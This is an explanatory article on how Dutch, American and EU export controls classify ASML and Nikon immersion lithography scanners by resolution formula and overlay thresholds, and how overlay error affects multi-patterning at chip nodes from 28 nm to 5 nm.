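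The bureau also wrote that it was acting "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". *Technical Proposals*, an undated annex on a Latvian government website, contains a text in Wassenaar's numbering that includes the K of 0.25 and the 1.50 nm overlay limit. The annex describes its proposals as additions that leave the agreed controls in place.

The EU took the same approach on 15 November 2025, so its list now has two K factors. In the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), item 3B001.f still has a K of 0.35 and no overlay limit for scanners, while the new item 3B501.f has a K of 0.25 and the 1.50 nm limit. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* reports that some items in that update were not yet on the multilateral lists, which suggests that Wassenaar had not adopted 0.25 by then.

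An exporter who reads only 3B001.f would calculate an MRF of 50 nm for an immersion scanner and could wrongly conclude that it needs no licence. Each entry cross-references the other to prevent this mistake.

The two entries also overlapped at first because both covered wavelengths shorter than 193 nm. The European Commission's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2025/2003 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish version of a correction dated 9 February 2026, marked that criterion in 3B501 as not used. For scanners, 3B501.f.1 now contains only the DUV criteria. AEB's summary of the November 2026 update mentions no change to either K factor, but it refers to amended parameters without listing them.

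### Does the formula describe real resolution?

The legal formula sets K at 0.25, the theoretical minimum, so the resolution it gives is finer than any dense lines a scanner prints in a single exposure. ASML's specified resolution is coarser than the formula's result by 2.3 nm for the 1980Di and by 13 nm for dry 193 nm scanners.

Graphien objects to fixing k1 at all, arguing that the result does not represent any system's real resolution. Graphien says a lithographer drafting such a rule would "simply specify the maximum lens size".

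The physics in this criticism is correct, but a rule for classifying machines before they are sold has different requirements from a formula for setting up production. The value of k1 varies between production processes. At the k1 of 0.4 that Lin gave for logic chips in 2006, the 1980Di's resolution would be 57 nm instead of 38 nm. If the law used the resolution each customer achieved, the same machine could need a licence for one buyer and not for another.

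A fixed K removes this uncertainty. Officials can work out the MRF from the wavelength and maximum NA on a specification sheet, and a manufacturer can't escape the limit by quoting a more cautious resolution. A K of 0.25 has a further advantage over other fixed values because k1 cannot go lower in a single exposure, so the classification will not become outdated as fabs get better at using the machine.

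The exact value of K also matters less than the criticism implies. For scanners with an NA of 1.35 or 0.93, any K from 0.22 to 0.31 puts the immersion machine within the 45 nm limit and the dry 193 nm machine outside it. ASML's own resolution figures, 38 nm for the immersion machine and 65 nm for the dry one, give the same result. The practical problem with the old K of 0.35 was that it was above this range.

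Lawmakers sometimes set a limit by the size of the features a machine can actually produce. The European entry for imprint lithography, which presses a pattern into the resist with a template, covers equipment capable of producing features of 45 nm or less, without using a formula. This equipment has no projection lens from which to calculate a resolution. For a scanner, the nearest equivalent would be a test print, and the parties would have to agree on the pattern, illumination and resist.

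Graphien's alternative is stronger on clarity. For 193 nm scanners, a limit of "NA of 1.07 or more" would cover almost the same machines as the present formula, and readers would not mistake it for a chip generation or a measured line width. It would also have shown the change in K that brought immersion scanners under export control. The published limit stayed at 45 nm between the old and new rules, but the NA needed to reach it fell from an impossible 1.50 to 1.07, so readers who compared only the published limits would have missed the change.

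The formula has the advantage of covering several wavelengths with one limit, since a 248 nm scanner needs a larger aperture to print the same feature, but this makes little difference for current machines.

Neither version would settle whether a software lock lowers a scanner's "maximum numerical aperture", the term used in the legal definitions. Graphien points out that software can restrict the lens and that ASML could set such a restriction at the factory. An immersion scanner limited to an NA of 1.05 would have a calculated resolution of 46.0 nm.

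Graphien discusses a limit of about 1.1, but at exactly 1.1 the score is 43.9 nm, which is still within the controlled range. Graphien estimates that the limit would leave YMTC, a Chinese buyer that makes flash memory, about 20 per cent behind its competitors in memory capacity, and the company would have to replace the masks for every layer.

### Would the resolution test ban every immersion scanner?

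Graphien also argues that a K of 0.25 puts all immersion scanners in breach of the resolution rule, even the 1700i, which had been out of production for more than a decade. On this reading, the Dutch regulation of June 2023 already banned them all, but the government chose not to enforce it. Graphien treats the resolution and overlay limits as separate rules, either of which is enough to require a licence.

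The legal texts cover a DUV scanner only if it meets both criteria. The Dutch regulation, as printed in the Staatscourant, joins them with "en" ("and"), while the American entry and the European item 3B501 apply to machines "having all of the following". *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a slide presentation that uses ASML's DUV equipment as an example of the new European control, also joins the criteria with "and", though it gives the item a different code from the one in the Official Journal.

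The 1980Di has a DCO of 1.6 nm, so the 2023 Dutch item did not cover it and the government had no ban on it to enforce.

As Graphien points out, the resolution criterion alone would cover every immersion scanner with an NA of 1.07 or more, regardless of age or accuracy. Only the overlay figure can separate these scanners from one another.

The older European item 3B001.f already has the structure Graphien describes, because a scanner is controlled if it meets any one of the item's criteria, and none of them concerns overlay. If the EU changed the K factor in that item from 0.35 to 0.25, all these immersion scanners would need a licence. The Dutch, American and European lists each introduced the lower K together with an overlay limit.

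## Which scanners fall on each side of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres?

ASML's NXT:2000i and all its later immersion scanners have a DCO of 1.50 nm or less. The NXT:1970Ci and 1980Di fall between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, while the NXT:1965Ci and the older 1950i are above 2.40 nm and need no licence under the scanner items. Nikon's S635E has a specified limit of exactly 1.5 nm, which puts it in the more strictly controlled group. ASML's 2000i, 1980Di and 1965Ci are each only 0.1 nm from a threshold.

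This classification uses the overlay that each manufacturer specifies. The same machines often do better in tests, and software can make them do worse.

### How ASML measures DCO

DCO is one of several overlay tests at ASML. An account of the NXT:2050i by Raaijmakers gives the main steps:

1. Engineers load a special overlay mask. Its marks form a grid of 7 × 7, so each exposure field receives 49 of them.
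2. The scanner clamps a wafer to one of its two chucks and measures the wafer's position, shape and height. The chuck then moves under the lens, where sensors mounted beside the wafer locate the mask.
3. The scanner prints the marks as the first layer.
4. It aligns the wafer again on the same chuck and prints a second set of marks as the next layer.
5. The alignment sensor reads the positions of both sets.
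6. Engineers plot the difference at each point as a vector, an arrow whose length and direction show how far and which way the second layer slipped.

Nikon quotes its scanners' speed for wafers with 96 fields. On such a wafer, 49 marks per field would give about 4,700 arrows.

The pattern of arrows helps engineers find the cause of an error. If all the arrows have the same direction and length, the whole layer has shifted and a single correction removes the error. In the 2050i, ASML dealt with errors that varied from row to row and field to field because the accelerating stages made the machine vibrate. A stiffer wafer stage with built-in damping cut these errors by more than half. Some errors never appear in the test, such as lens distortions that are identical in both layers and therefore cancel out.

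### Specified limits and best results

ASML specifies a maximum of 1.6 nm for the 1980Di across the full wafer, including near the edge.

The industry calls the best outcome in a series of tests a "champion" result. When ASML (2015) announced the first shipment of the 1980Di, it reported a demonstrated DCO of 1.2 nm, a quarter below the specified limit, and an MMO of about 2 nm, against a specification of 2.5 nm. The 2050i's best wafers were 20 to 30 per cent below the specified 1 nm.

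Manufacturers need this margin because machines differ and their performance drifts. Every scanner they deliver has to meet the specification, but they can set a record with one good run. The gap matters most to export control for the 1980Di, because the 1.50 nm threshold lies between its two figures.

### The models and their licence status

All ten machines in the table have an NA of 1.35 and a quoted resolution of 38 nm, so only overlay determines which side of each threshold they fall on. The last three columns show which government's licence the scanner items require for shipping a new machine from its home country to China. In the year column, "by" means the machine was already on the market in that year.

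| Model | Year | DCO | MMO | Wafers per hour | From September 2023 | From November 2023 | From September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML NXT:1950i | 2010 | 3 nm | – | 175 | None | None | None |
| ASML NXT:1965Ci | – | 2.5 nm | 4.5 nm | – | None | None | None |
| ASML NXT:1970Ci | by 2015 | 1.50–2.40 nm (inferred) | – | about 250 | None | US, for some fabs | Dutch |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 275 | None | US, for some fabs | Dutch |
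| ASML NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4 nm | – | 275 | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| ASML NXT:2050i | by 2021 | 1.0 nm | – | 295 | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| ASML NXT:2100i | by 2023 | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | 295 | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| ASML NXT:2150i | – | 1.50 nm or less (inferred) | – | about 310 | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| Nikon S635E | – | 1.5 nm | 2.1 nm | 275 | Japanese | Japanese | Japanese |
| Nikon S636E | – | not published | 2.1 nm | 280 | Japanese | Japanese | Japanese |

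The overlay figures for the 1965Ci come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*, and those for the 1950i, 2000i and 2050i come from Raaijmakers. He describes the 1950i and 2000i figures only as "overlay error", but he presents all three as one series, and the 2050i figure is a dedicated chuck overlay (DCO). Shilov's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (2018) dates the 2000i's first volume shipments to the second quarter of 2018. The speed of the 2100i comes from Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*.

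ASML's licensing statements fill two gaps in the DCO column. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) says that the September 2024 amendment moved the "1970i and 1980i" from American to Dutch licensing, while the 2000i and all later immersion systems already needed a Dutch licence. The 1970Ci's DCO must therefore be above 1.50 nm and no higher than 2.40 nm, and the 2150i's must be at or below 1.50 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* gives only the scanner's gains over the 2100i, which are 15 per cent better on-product overlay and 5 per cent more throughput.

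The American rule in the November 2023 column covered the 1970Ci and 1980Di only when they were going to factories for advanced logic or memory chips. ASML wrote in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule restricted "certain mid critical" immersion systems for a limited number of advanced factories. Bits&Chips (2023) reported a similar initial assessment from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive. Most Chinese buyers could therefore still order a 1980Di without an American licence in early 2024, but since September 2024 all of them have needed a Dutch licence.

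ASML could still sell scanners with a Dutch entry in the table if it had a licence. In 2023 it held one to ship the 2050i and 2100i, which the Dutch government partly revoked around the end of that year, affecting a small number of customers in China.

### Figures that look like DCO

Anyone classifying a scanner from its product page can easily pick the wrong overlay figure. ASML lists 2.5 nm for three of these machines, but for a different measure each time. The figure is the DCO of the 1965Ci and the MMO of the 1980Di. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives it as the on-product overlay when the 2000i prints one layer and an EUV scanner prints the other, and lists no DCO. A reader who mistook this figure for a DCO would place the 2000i outside both controlled ranges, although it has needed a Dutch licence since September 2023.

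Even the MMO column mixes two measurement methods. ASML measures a machine against a reference wafer, while Nikon prints one layer on one scanner and the next layer on another scanner of the same model. If two ASML machines deviate from the reference in opposite directions, the error between them is larger than either machine's error against the reference.

Nikon's machines are harder to classify because the company has changed which overlay figures it publishes. An older Nikon line-up gives single-machine overlay, Nikon's name for DCO, as 1.5 nm for the S635E and 2 nm for the S622D. Nikon's current *Lineup* page gives only MMO for all its immersion scanners. The S636E has the same MMO as the S635E, so its DCO is probably also about 1.5 nm or less.

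The S625E, a third current model, has an MMO of 2.5 nm, which is not enough to classify it. MMO was 1.4 times DCO for the S635E and 1.75 times DCO for the S622D. Applying these ratios to the S625E gives a DCO of 1.8 nm or 1.4 nm, which are on opposite sides of the 1.50 nm threshold.

The export notice on Nikon's page doesn't help to sort them either, because it applies the same requirement for government authorisation to everything listed there except inspection equipment, down to i-line steppers. The exact DCO may therefore make no difference for new machines leaving Japan, but it matters when a used Nikon scanner leaves another country. If a German chipmaker sells an S635E to a Chinese buyer, the specified DCO of 1.5 nm puts the machine on the EU list. At 1.6 nm, it would fall only under the Dutch national list, which does not automatically apply to exports from Germany.

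### Which value is the "maximum"?

The Dutch regulations in the Staatscourant refer to a "maximale" (maximum) DCO value without explaining the word. It could mean the largest error the specification allows, which is 1.6 nm for the 1980Di. It could also mean the best accuracy the machine can reach, which ASML's announcement puts at 1.2 nm, or the largest error found when an individual scanner is tested. Under this last reading, a 1980Di that tested at 1.4 nm before delivery would fall under the stricter item, while another from the same production line might not.

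A larger overlay value means a worse machine, so "maximum" overlay most naturally means the worst error within the specification. The resolution formula also contains a maximum, but it doesn't settle the question because maximum numerical aperture describes the lens at its most capable.

Practice supports that reading. If the 1.2 nm result had counted, the 1980Di would have needed a Dutch licence from September 2023, and neither government would have had a reason to create a separate range for it. The Dutch explanatory note of 2024 describes scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nm as newly subject to licensing, and ASML applied that change to the 1980i. The ministry had involved the affected companies in preparing the amendment, so both probably shared this understanding. This is still an inference from their conduct, and a court or a new minister could read the word differently.

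The exporter first states the value, decides whether its machine falls under an item and, if so, applies to Customs. According to the 2023 explanatory note in the Staatscourant, Customs can ask an applicant for technical specifications. But an exporter that concludes its scanner is above 2.40 nm doesn't apply, so Customs can't use that power, and officials have to find out about the sale in another way. ASML and Nikon publish specifications and sell to customers who test the machines they buy, so a false figure would be hard to hide. A dealer in used scanners may have no current figure.

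Near a threshold, the lack of a test procedure in the rules can change the result, because it leaves several choices open:

- **Direction.** Engineers can state the horizontal and vertical errors separately or give the full length of the arrow. An error of 1.2 nm in each direction makes an arrow 1.7 nm long.
- **Statistics.** Suppose the errors on a wafer are random, follow a normal distribution around zero and have a standard deviation of 0.5 nm. Three standard deviations give a score of 1.5 nm, but the largest of 4,700 errors would typically be about 1.9 nm.
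- **Speed.** A scanner can align more accurately if it takes more time over each wafer, and the definition sets no speed.

None of this has mattered much for ASML's new machines, because all parties have used the company's published figures. It would matter if a manufacturer chose its own method with the thresholds in mind. Regulators can be more exact. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) explains how to measure a chip's area for a different threshold, including how to treat memory blocks and stacked chips.

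A smaller problem is that data sheets give overlay to one decimal place and the rules use two. Because the limits are inclusive, the S635E's classification is still clear.

### Can software make a scanner less accurate?

A scanner's overlay depends partly on its settings. Bart Paarhuis of ASML told Raaijmakers that the company could easily raise throughput by shortening the time for temperature conditioning or sensor measurements, but that overlay and focus would worsen. The 2000i could measure 28 alignment marks per wafer at 275 wafers an hour. At 295 an hour, without faster measurement, it would have had time for only 20 and would have measured each wafer's shape in less detail.

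Software corrections also improve overlay. The pellicle, a thin film that keeps dust off the mask, bends as the mask accelerates and shifts the image by 0.5 to 1 nm. ASML found this error when matching DUV scanners to EUV ones. A model on the scanner now predicts the bending and corrects the shift to within 0.1 to 0.2 nm, so most of the error would return if ASML switched the model off. Nikon offers some corrections as extras. Nikon Precision's *Options and Upgrades* lists one for individual exposure fields that improves overlay and is available for the S635E, the S636E and several older models. Two scanners of the same model can therefore leave the factory with different alignment software.

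Lithos Graphien predicted in 2023 that ASML would respond to the 2.4 nm line by shipping the same 1980Di hardware with software that limits its overlay. In a later article in *Lithography*, Graphien suggested a limit of 2.5 nm and compared the idea to the slower chips Nvidia designed for China to meet American rules. ASML could send the restriction to installed machines as a remote update. It could also lift the restriction if the rules eased or the owner sold the scanner to a company outside China, so the machine would keep its resale value. Customers don't normally want to give up accuracy, as Paarhuis said, but a chipmaker that would otherwise get no machine might accept the limit. The limited 1980Di could still be much faster than the 1950i.

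There is no good evidence that ASML has sold such a version. Tom's Hardware's *ASML May Release China-Specific Versions of Lithography Tools* repeated a report by the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes that ASML was considering a special 1980Di. The article discussed a coarser resolution, not a poorer overlay. An updated version of the article, on 3DTested, is headlined *ASML Denies Report it Was Working on China-Specific Lithography Tools*.

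If ASML offered a 1980Di with a specified DCO of 2.5 nm, it could argue from the wording of the Dutch item that the machine needs no licence. The resolution criterion covers scanners "capable of" printing fine patterns, but the overlay criterion has no such phrase and refers only to a maximum value. Both governments have so far read that value as the specified limit, and 2.5 nm is outside the controlled range. Officials could answer that the hardware has not changed and that a removable setting does not alter what the scanner is, and the regulation does not settle the question.

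ASML would probably need permission to remove the limit later and restore full accuracy for a Chinese customer. The Dutch list covers software specially designed for using a controlled scanner, and since December 2024 American law has treated unlocking keys like the software they unlock. These controls have little force over a factory that restores full accuracy without ASML's help. One reader of Graphien's article expected Chinese engineers to manage this and called a software limit more of a speed bump than a roadblock. According to Graphien, ASML tracks and monitors every machine. Monitoring could reveal that a customer had removed the restriction, but would not by itself reverse the change.

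Overlay can also improve after export on a machine that never had a software limit. In 2015, ASML offered to upgrade every installed 1970Ci to the performance of the 1980Di, and it offered upgrades for earlier NXT models too. The 1970Ci upgrade keeps a machine within the same range. An upgrade that took a 1965Ci from 2.5 to 2.4 nm would move it across the threshold, and whether the supplier needs a licence depends on the rules for components and software. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese factories have turned to reverse engineering and grey-market components to improve overlay on installed machines.

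Regulators could make software limits useless by defining DCO as the best value the hardware can reach with any available software. If they kept the current thresholds, this definition would reclassify some machines. The 1980Di, which has been shown to reach 1.2 nm, would move into the stricter group. The 1965Ci would probably come under control, because its best results would be about 1.9 nm if they are also a quarter below its specification.

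## How do resolution and overlay translate into chip generations?

An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm in one exposure, which is enough for 28 nm chips. For the 14, 7 and 5 nm generations, chipmakers must build the finest layers from several exposures or process steps, and overlay limits how many they can combine before too many chips fail. This limit tightens gradually as overlay error grows, so scanners with a DCO of 1.4 and 1.6 nm produce almost the same patterns, even though they fall on opposite sides of the 1.50 nm threshold.

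### Where a single exposure stops

Real layers contain line ends and bends as well as parallel lines, so designers leave some margin above ASML's quoted 38 nm. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013), a joint forecast by chipmakers and their suppliers, put the practical limit of an immersion scanner at a half-pitch of 40 nm (a pitch of 80 nm).

The roadmap's 2015 edition calls such limits "cliffs", because a chipmaker that goes even slightly below one needs a new machine or a different process for that layer. It cites a 22 nm logic chip whose finest wiring had a pitch of exactly 80 nm. The chip's designers chose 84 nm for the lowest metal layer, which had a more complicated layout. The next cliffs for immersion scanners are at a pitch of 40 nm, the limit of pattern doubling, and 20 nm, the limit of pattern quadrupling.

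### Splitting a layer between masks

The most direct way past the limit is to print every other line and then return to print the lines in between. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch, or LELE. For lines at a pitch of 40 nm, it works as follows:

1. Software divides the layer between two masks, each with lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. The fab coats the wafer with resist, exposes it through one mask and etches the pattern into a hard mask, a tough film that stores the pattern for later.
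3. It strips the resist, applies a new coat and returns the wafer to a scanner.
4. The scanner aligns the other mask so that its lines fall midway between the existing ones, and exposes the wafer again.
5. The fab etches the new lines and transfers the combined pattern into the material below.

Each line in this example is 20 nm wide, although the scanner's resolution is 38 nm. The optical limit applies to the pitch, so a fab can adjust the exposure and etching to make lines much narrower than the spaces between them.

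The separate etches are necessary because ordinary resist adds up all the light it receives. If the fab exposed one coat of resist through both masks, the bright stripes from one exposure would fall on the dark stripes from the other. The resist would receive almost the same dose everywhere and record no lines.

A fab can extend the method to three or four masks. For parallel lines, the pitch determines how many it needs, because the lines on each mask must be at least 76 nm apart. At a final pitch of 36 nm, two masks would each have lines 72 nm apart, which is slightly too close, so the layer needs three masks.

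Layouts with holes or bends are harder to divide among masks. *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019) treats the task as a graph-colouring problem. Each feature is a point, and a link joins any two features too close to print together. The software gives each point a colour, which stands for a mask, so that linked points get different colours. Three features that are all too close to one another therefore need three masks.

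Each added mask also makes alignment harder, because any pair of masks can be misaligned. Two masks form one pair, three form three, and four form six.

### What 1.4, 1.6 and 2.5 nm do to a pattern

The roadmap's 2007 edition gives a formula for the spaces between lines from two exposures:

space = pitch − average line width ± overlay error

At a 40 nm pitch, lines 20 nm wide should leave spaces of 20 nm. If the scanner places the second set of lines too far to one side, the spaces alternate between too narrow and too wide. The overlay errors in this table are the DCOs of ASML's 2000i, 1980Di and 1965Ci.

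| Overlay error | Narrow space | Wide space | Deviation from 20 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 nm | 18.6 nm | 21.4 nm | 7% |
| 1.6 nm | 18.4 nm | 21.6 nm | 8% |
| 2.5 nm | 17.5 nm | 22.5 nm | 12.5% |

The lines keep their width, so the spaces between them change width by the full overlay error. In a chip's wiring, these spaces hold the insulation between neighbouring wires. An overlay error of 2.5 nm makes the electric field across the narrowed spaces about 14 per cent stronger than intended, so the insulation is more likely to break down. The field is about 9 per cent stronger at 1.6 nm and about 8 per cent stronger at 1.4 nm.

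The scanners on either side of the 1.50 nm threshold thus produce spaces that differ by 0.2 nm, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal, and this geometry does not change abruptly at the threshold.

The 2013 roadmap required lines and spaces to stay within 12 per cent of their intended size, which allows an error of 2.4 nm in a 20 nm space. The 1965Ci's larger overlay error, 2.5 nm, exceeds that allowance even if every line has exactly the right width.

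Real lines also vary in width. If the widths from each exposure vary independently by up to 1.5 nm, combining this variation statistically with the overlay error gives a total error of 1.8 nm for the 2000i, 1.9 nm for the 1980Di and 2.7 nm for the 1965Ci. The first two machines still meet the 12 per cent target. The target is for good yield, though, and some chips that miss it still work.

### Self-aligned patterning

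Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids the overlay error between lines by printing them with a single exposure. The scanner prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm, and the fab trims them to a width of 20 nm. It then deposits a film 20 nm thick over everything and etches straight down, leaving strips of film, called spacers, only on the sides of the mandrels. When the fab removes the mandrels, two spacers remain for each one, so the pitch halves to 40 nm.

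The fab can use these spacers as new mandrels and repeat the deposition and etching. This process, called self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), reduces the pitch from 80 nm to 20 nm and still uses one exposure for the lines.

The spaces can still be uneven if the mandrels are the wrong width. If they are 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, for example, the spaces alternate between 22 and 18 nm. For double patterning, the 2013 roadmap allowed the mandrel width to vary by 6 per cent of the half-pitch and its average to be off by 4 per cent, which is 1.2 and 0.8 nm for lines at a pitch of 40 nm. The limit for the film thickness was 3 per cent, or 0.6 nm, for each kind of error. The scanner affects the width of the mandrels, but its overlay does not affect the spacing of the lines.

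The method restricts the design because the spacers form long parallel lines. *Overlay and edge placement control strategies for the 7nm node* (Mulkens, Hanna and colleagues, 2015) contrasts the one-directional layouts that multi-patterning needs with EUV, which can print patterns in two directions. The 2013 roadmap forecast that makers of logic chips and DRAM, the working memory in computers, would keep using LELE for metal layers too complicated for SADP.

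### Why cuts and contacts still need overlay

The film also covers the ends of each mandrel, so the spacers form closed loops. A fab needs another exposure, with a cut mask, to remove the loop ends and divide the long lines into separate pieces. Each cut must go all the way through one line without damaging the next, so the scanner has to align the cut mask with the existing lines.

To estimate the allowed overlay error for such a cut, the 2013 roadmap starts with a quarter of the pitch, because the edge of an ideal cut falls halfway between two lines. It then subtracts half the error in the spaces whose width varies most, and 5 per cent of the pitch for variation in the size of the cut. This leaves about 6.9 nm (10 − 1.1 − 2) for lines at a 40 nm pitch, and about 5.2 nm for SAQP lines at a 30 nm pitch.

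These allowances are much looser than the 2.4 nm for lines split between two masks, so self-aligned patterning needs less precise alignment. The allowances still tighten as the pitch shrinks, and the fab may have to divide the cuts among several masks because they are too close together to print at once.

The layout determines how much of a pattern is vulnerable to overlay errors. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) describes a feature with a spacer along one edge and the boundary of a second mask along the other. If that mask shifts, only the second edge moves, which changes the feature's width. Designers can sometimes prevent this by flipping a neighbouring block of circuitry, which puts a spacer along both edges.

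Contacts and vias, the similar plugs between metal layers, have the same problem. SADP spaces the lines evenly, but it does not help the scanner place a hole over the right line.

Holes also benefit less from additional exposures. Two exposures halve the pitch of parallel lines but reduce the pitch of a dense array of holes by only 29 per cent, because the extra holes have to fit in two directions. Halving the array's pitch takes four exposures. According to the 2013 roadmap, hole arrays need double patterning below a pitch of 100 nm, three or four exposures below 72 nm, and more than four below 54 nm.

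Fabs can also loosen the overlay requirement for holes. They can print an opening larger than the intended hole and choose an etch that removes only the material above the target line. Hard material on either side stops the etch, so small sideways errors in the opening no longer matter. *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), from IRDS, the successor to the older roadmap, forecasts that advanced chips will make more use of such self-aligned vias and contacts.

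Graphien considers this trend a possible way around the export rules because it can make tight overlay unnecessary. It relies on many kinds of equipment that fabs also use for much older chips, so governments would find it hard to control. However, the methods add deposition and etching steps, and they usually protect the hole in only one direction.

### Edge placement error and overlay budgets

Whether a circuit works depends on where the edges of its features end up. Edge placement error (EPE) is the difference between an edge's intended and actual position. Semiconductor Engineering's *Patterning Problems Pile Up* lists the main components of EPE as variation in feature size, rough line edges, and overlay, both within a layer and between layers. If a contact is 2 nm too wide and 2.5 nm too far to the right, its right edge is 3.5 nm out of place, because half of the extra width falls on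 each side.

The same article gives a rule of thumb that a chip can tolerate a total EPE of about a quarter of the pitch. At a 40 nm pitch, the limit is about 10 nm, and overlay error can account for only part of that.

Shilov reports the overlay budgets that ASML worked with for two generations of logic chips:

| Node | On-product overlay | Scanner's share | ASML immersion scanner that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
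| 7 nm | 3.5 nm | 2.5 nm | NXT:1980D |
| 5 nm | 2.4 nm | 1.9 nm | NXT:2000i |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. On that basis, the 7 nm budget leaves about 2.4 nm for all errors that do not come from the scanner, and the 5 nm budget leaves about 1.5 nm.

These other errors make the difference between scanners smaller on the finished wafer. If other sources contribute 2.4 nm, a scanner error of 1.4 nm gives an on-product overlay of 2.8 nm and a scanner error of 1.6 nm gives 2.9 nm, so a 0.2 nm difference in DCO shrinks to 0.1 nm. A scanner error of 2.5 nm brings the total to 3.5 nm, which is the whole overlay budget for the 7 nm node.

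The scanner's share of the overlay budget for 7 nm equals the MMO that ASML specifies for the 1980Di, so ASML probably meant overlay between different machines. A fab that sends its wafers back to the same machine and chuck can work with the 1980Di's DCO of 1.6 nm instead, which leaves some margin. The 1965Ci's MMO of 4.5 nm would miss the 7 nm budget in normal operation, but its DCO of 2.5 nm would just meet it. Overlay alone therefore does not rule out 7 nm on the 1965Ci for a fab willing to keep each wafer on one machine and chuck.

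Other published overlay requirements differ from ASML's. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) gives 3.6 nm for the 7 nm node, 3.0 nm for 5 nm and 2.4 nm for 3 nm. Each is exactly a fifth of the finest metal half-pitch, so they appear to come from a rule of thumb rather than tests of when production fails. *Holistic feedforward control for the 5 nm logic node and beyond* (2019), which discusses fabs that combine DUV and EUV machines, puts the allowed overlay error at 2 nm or less.

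A fab that misses one of these targets can still make chips, but it may lose more of them to short circuits and open connections or have to space features further apart.

### From 28 nm to 5 nm

The table lists these requirements for four generations of logic chips. Fins are the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors in most chips from 22 nm onwards. The exposure counts, which exclude cuts, are for a fab that splits its finest metal lines between masks and has no EUV scanner.

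| Logic node | Fin pitch | Finest metal pitch | Exposures for those lines | On-product overlay needed | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | No fins | 80 nm or more (inferred) | 1 | About 8 nm (calculated) | Semiconductor Engineering |
| 14 nm | 40–52 nm (inferred) | About 52 nm | 2 | About 5 nm (calculated) | 2015 roadmap, Graphien |
| 7 nm | 32 nm | 36 nm | 3–4 | 3.5–3.6 nm | 2020 roadmap, Shilov, Graphien |
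| 5 nm | 28 nm | 28–30 nm | At least 3 (calculated) | 2.4–3.0 nm | 2020 roadmap, Shilov, Chen |

The lower metal pitch for 5 nm comes from Chen (2023), in *Application-Specific Lithography*. Chipmakers moved to multi-patterning at 22 and 20 nm, so one exposure must have been enough for the finest 28 nm wiring. The 14 nm metal pitch is the 2015 roadmap's figure for logic chips entering production that year, when 16 and 14 nm were the leading nodes. Some companies used wider pitches. The fins at 14 nm were at least as close together as the metal lines, but a single doubling could still produce them. The overlay figures for 28 and 14 nm come from applying the one-fifth rule to the metal half-pitch.

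The table shows the tightest dimensions, and companies have some freedom to avoid them. A pitch of 36 nm is just below the 40 nm threshold, so it requires three masks or SAQP. TSMC chose 40 nm for its first 7 nm process, so it could make the metal lines with SADP and use SAQP only for the fins. Its design rules also kept vias far enough apart to avoid splitting them between masks. These choices gave up a little density but saved several process steps.

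Moving from 7 nm to 5 nm does not by itself require more masks for the metal lines. Three masks are enough for any pitch down to about 25 nm, and self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) reaches 20 nm. Vias are a bigger problem, as their smallest pitch falls from 51 nm to 42 nm in the 2020 roadmap. If one immersion exposure can print a dense array of holes at a pitch of 100 nm, an array at 51 nm needs four exposures and one at 42 nm needs six.

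Real layouts are rarely that dense. According to *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias*, four masks could handle most practical layouts in 2019. At 5 nm, though, staying within four masks requires leaving more positions empty, which makes the chip larger.

### Why memory chips are different

DRAM consists largely of one small cell repeated billions of times, so its regular lines suit self-aligned patterning. The lines that form its transistors still have to be cut into separate islands, and the 2013 roadmap describes the overlay requirement for these cuts as moderately aggressive. The contacts to each cell also need accurate placement.

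DRAM's overlay requirements have tightened more slowly than logic's. In the 2020 roadmap, both start at 3.6 nm in 2018. By 2022 the logic requirement has fallen to 2.4 nm, but the DRAM requirement is still 3.4 nm because DRAM's half-pitch has shrunk by only 1 nm. The same roadmap projected that DRAM makers could continue using SAQP on immersion scanners down to a 10 nm half-pitch, although it also listed EUV as an option.

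DCO describes DRAM production more directly than logic production. According to Raaijmakers, ASML's memory customers asked for better overlay between successive layers exposed on the same DUV scanner, while its logic customers wanted better matching between DUV and EUV machines. Graphien likewise sees nothing to stop DRAM makers from keeping wafers on one machine, which would make DCO the relevant figure.

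Overlay is only one source of edge placement error. For a leading DRAM process, *Understanding advanced DRAM edge placement error budget and opportunities for control* also counts variation in feature size, local placement errors, etching and imperfect mask corrections. A better scanner does not remove these other errors.

NAND flash memory keeps data when the power is off. Its older, flat version once had the finest lines of any chip and was the first product to need SAQP. Even then, the cuts in those lines had a generous overlay tolerance. Manufacturers have since switched to 3D NAND, which adds capacity by stacking layers of memory cells. According to the 2020 roadmap, 3D NAND has relatively large features and does not need finer resolution to improve. Graphien concludes that flash makers can use any old immersion scanner, and that an overlay limit therefore does not constrain them.

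### Patterning steps with and without EUV

A 7 nm chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with DUV but only nine with EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. Semiconductor Engineering counts the masks for the whole chip:

- 40 to 50 for a 28 nm chip
- about 60 at 14 and 10 nm
- 80 to 85 at 7 nm without EUV, or 60 or fewer with it
- possibly 100 at 5 nm without EUV

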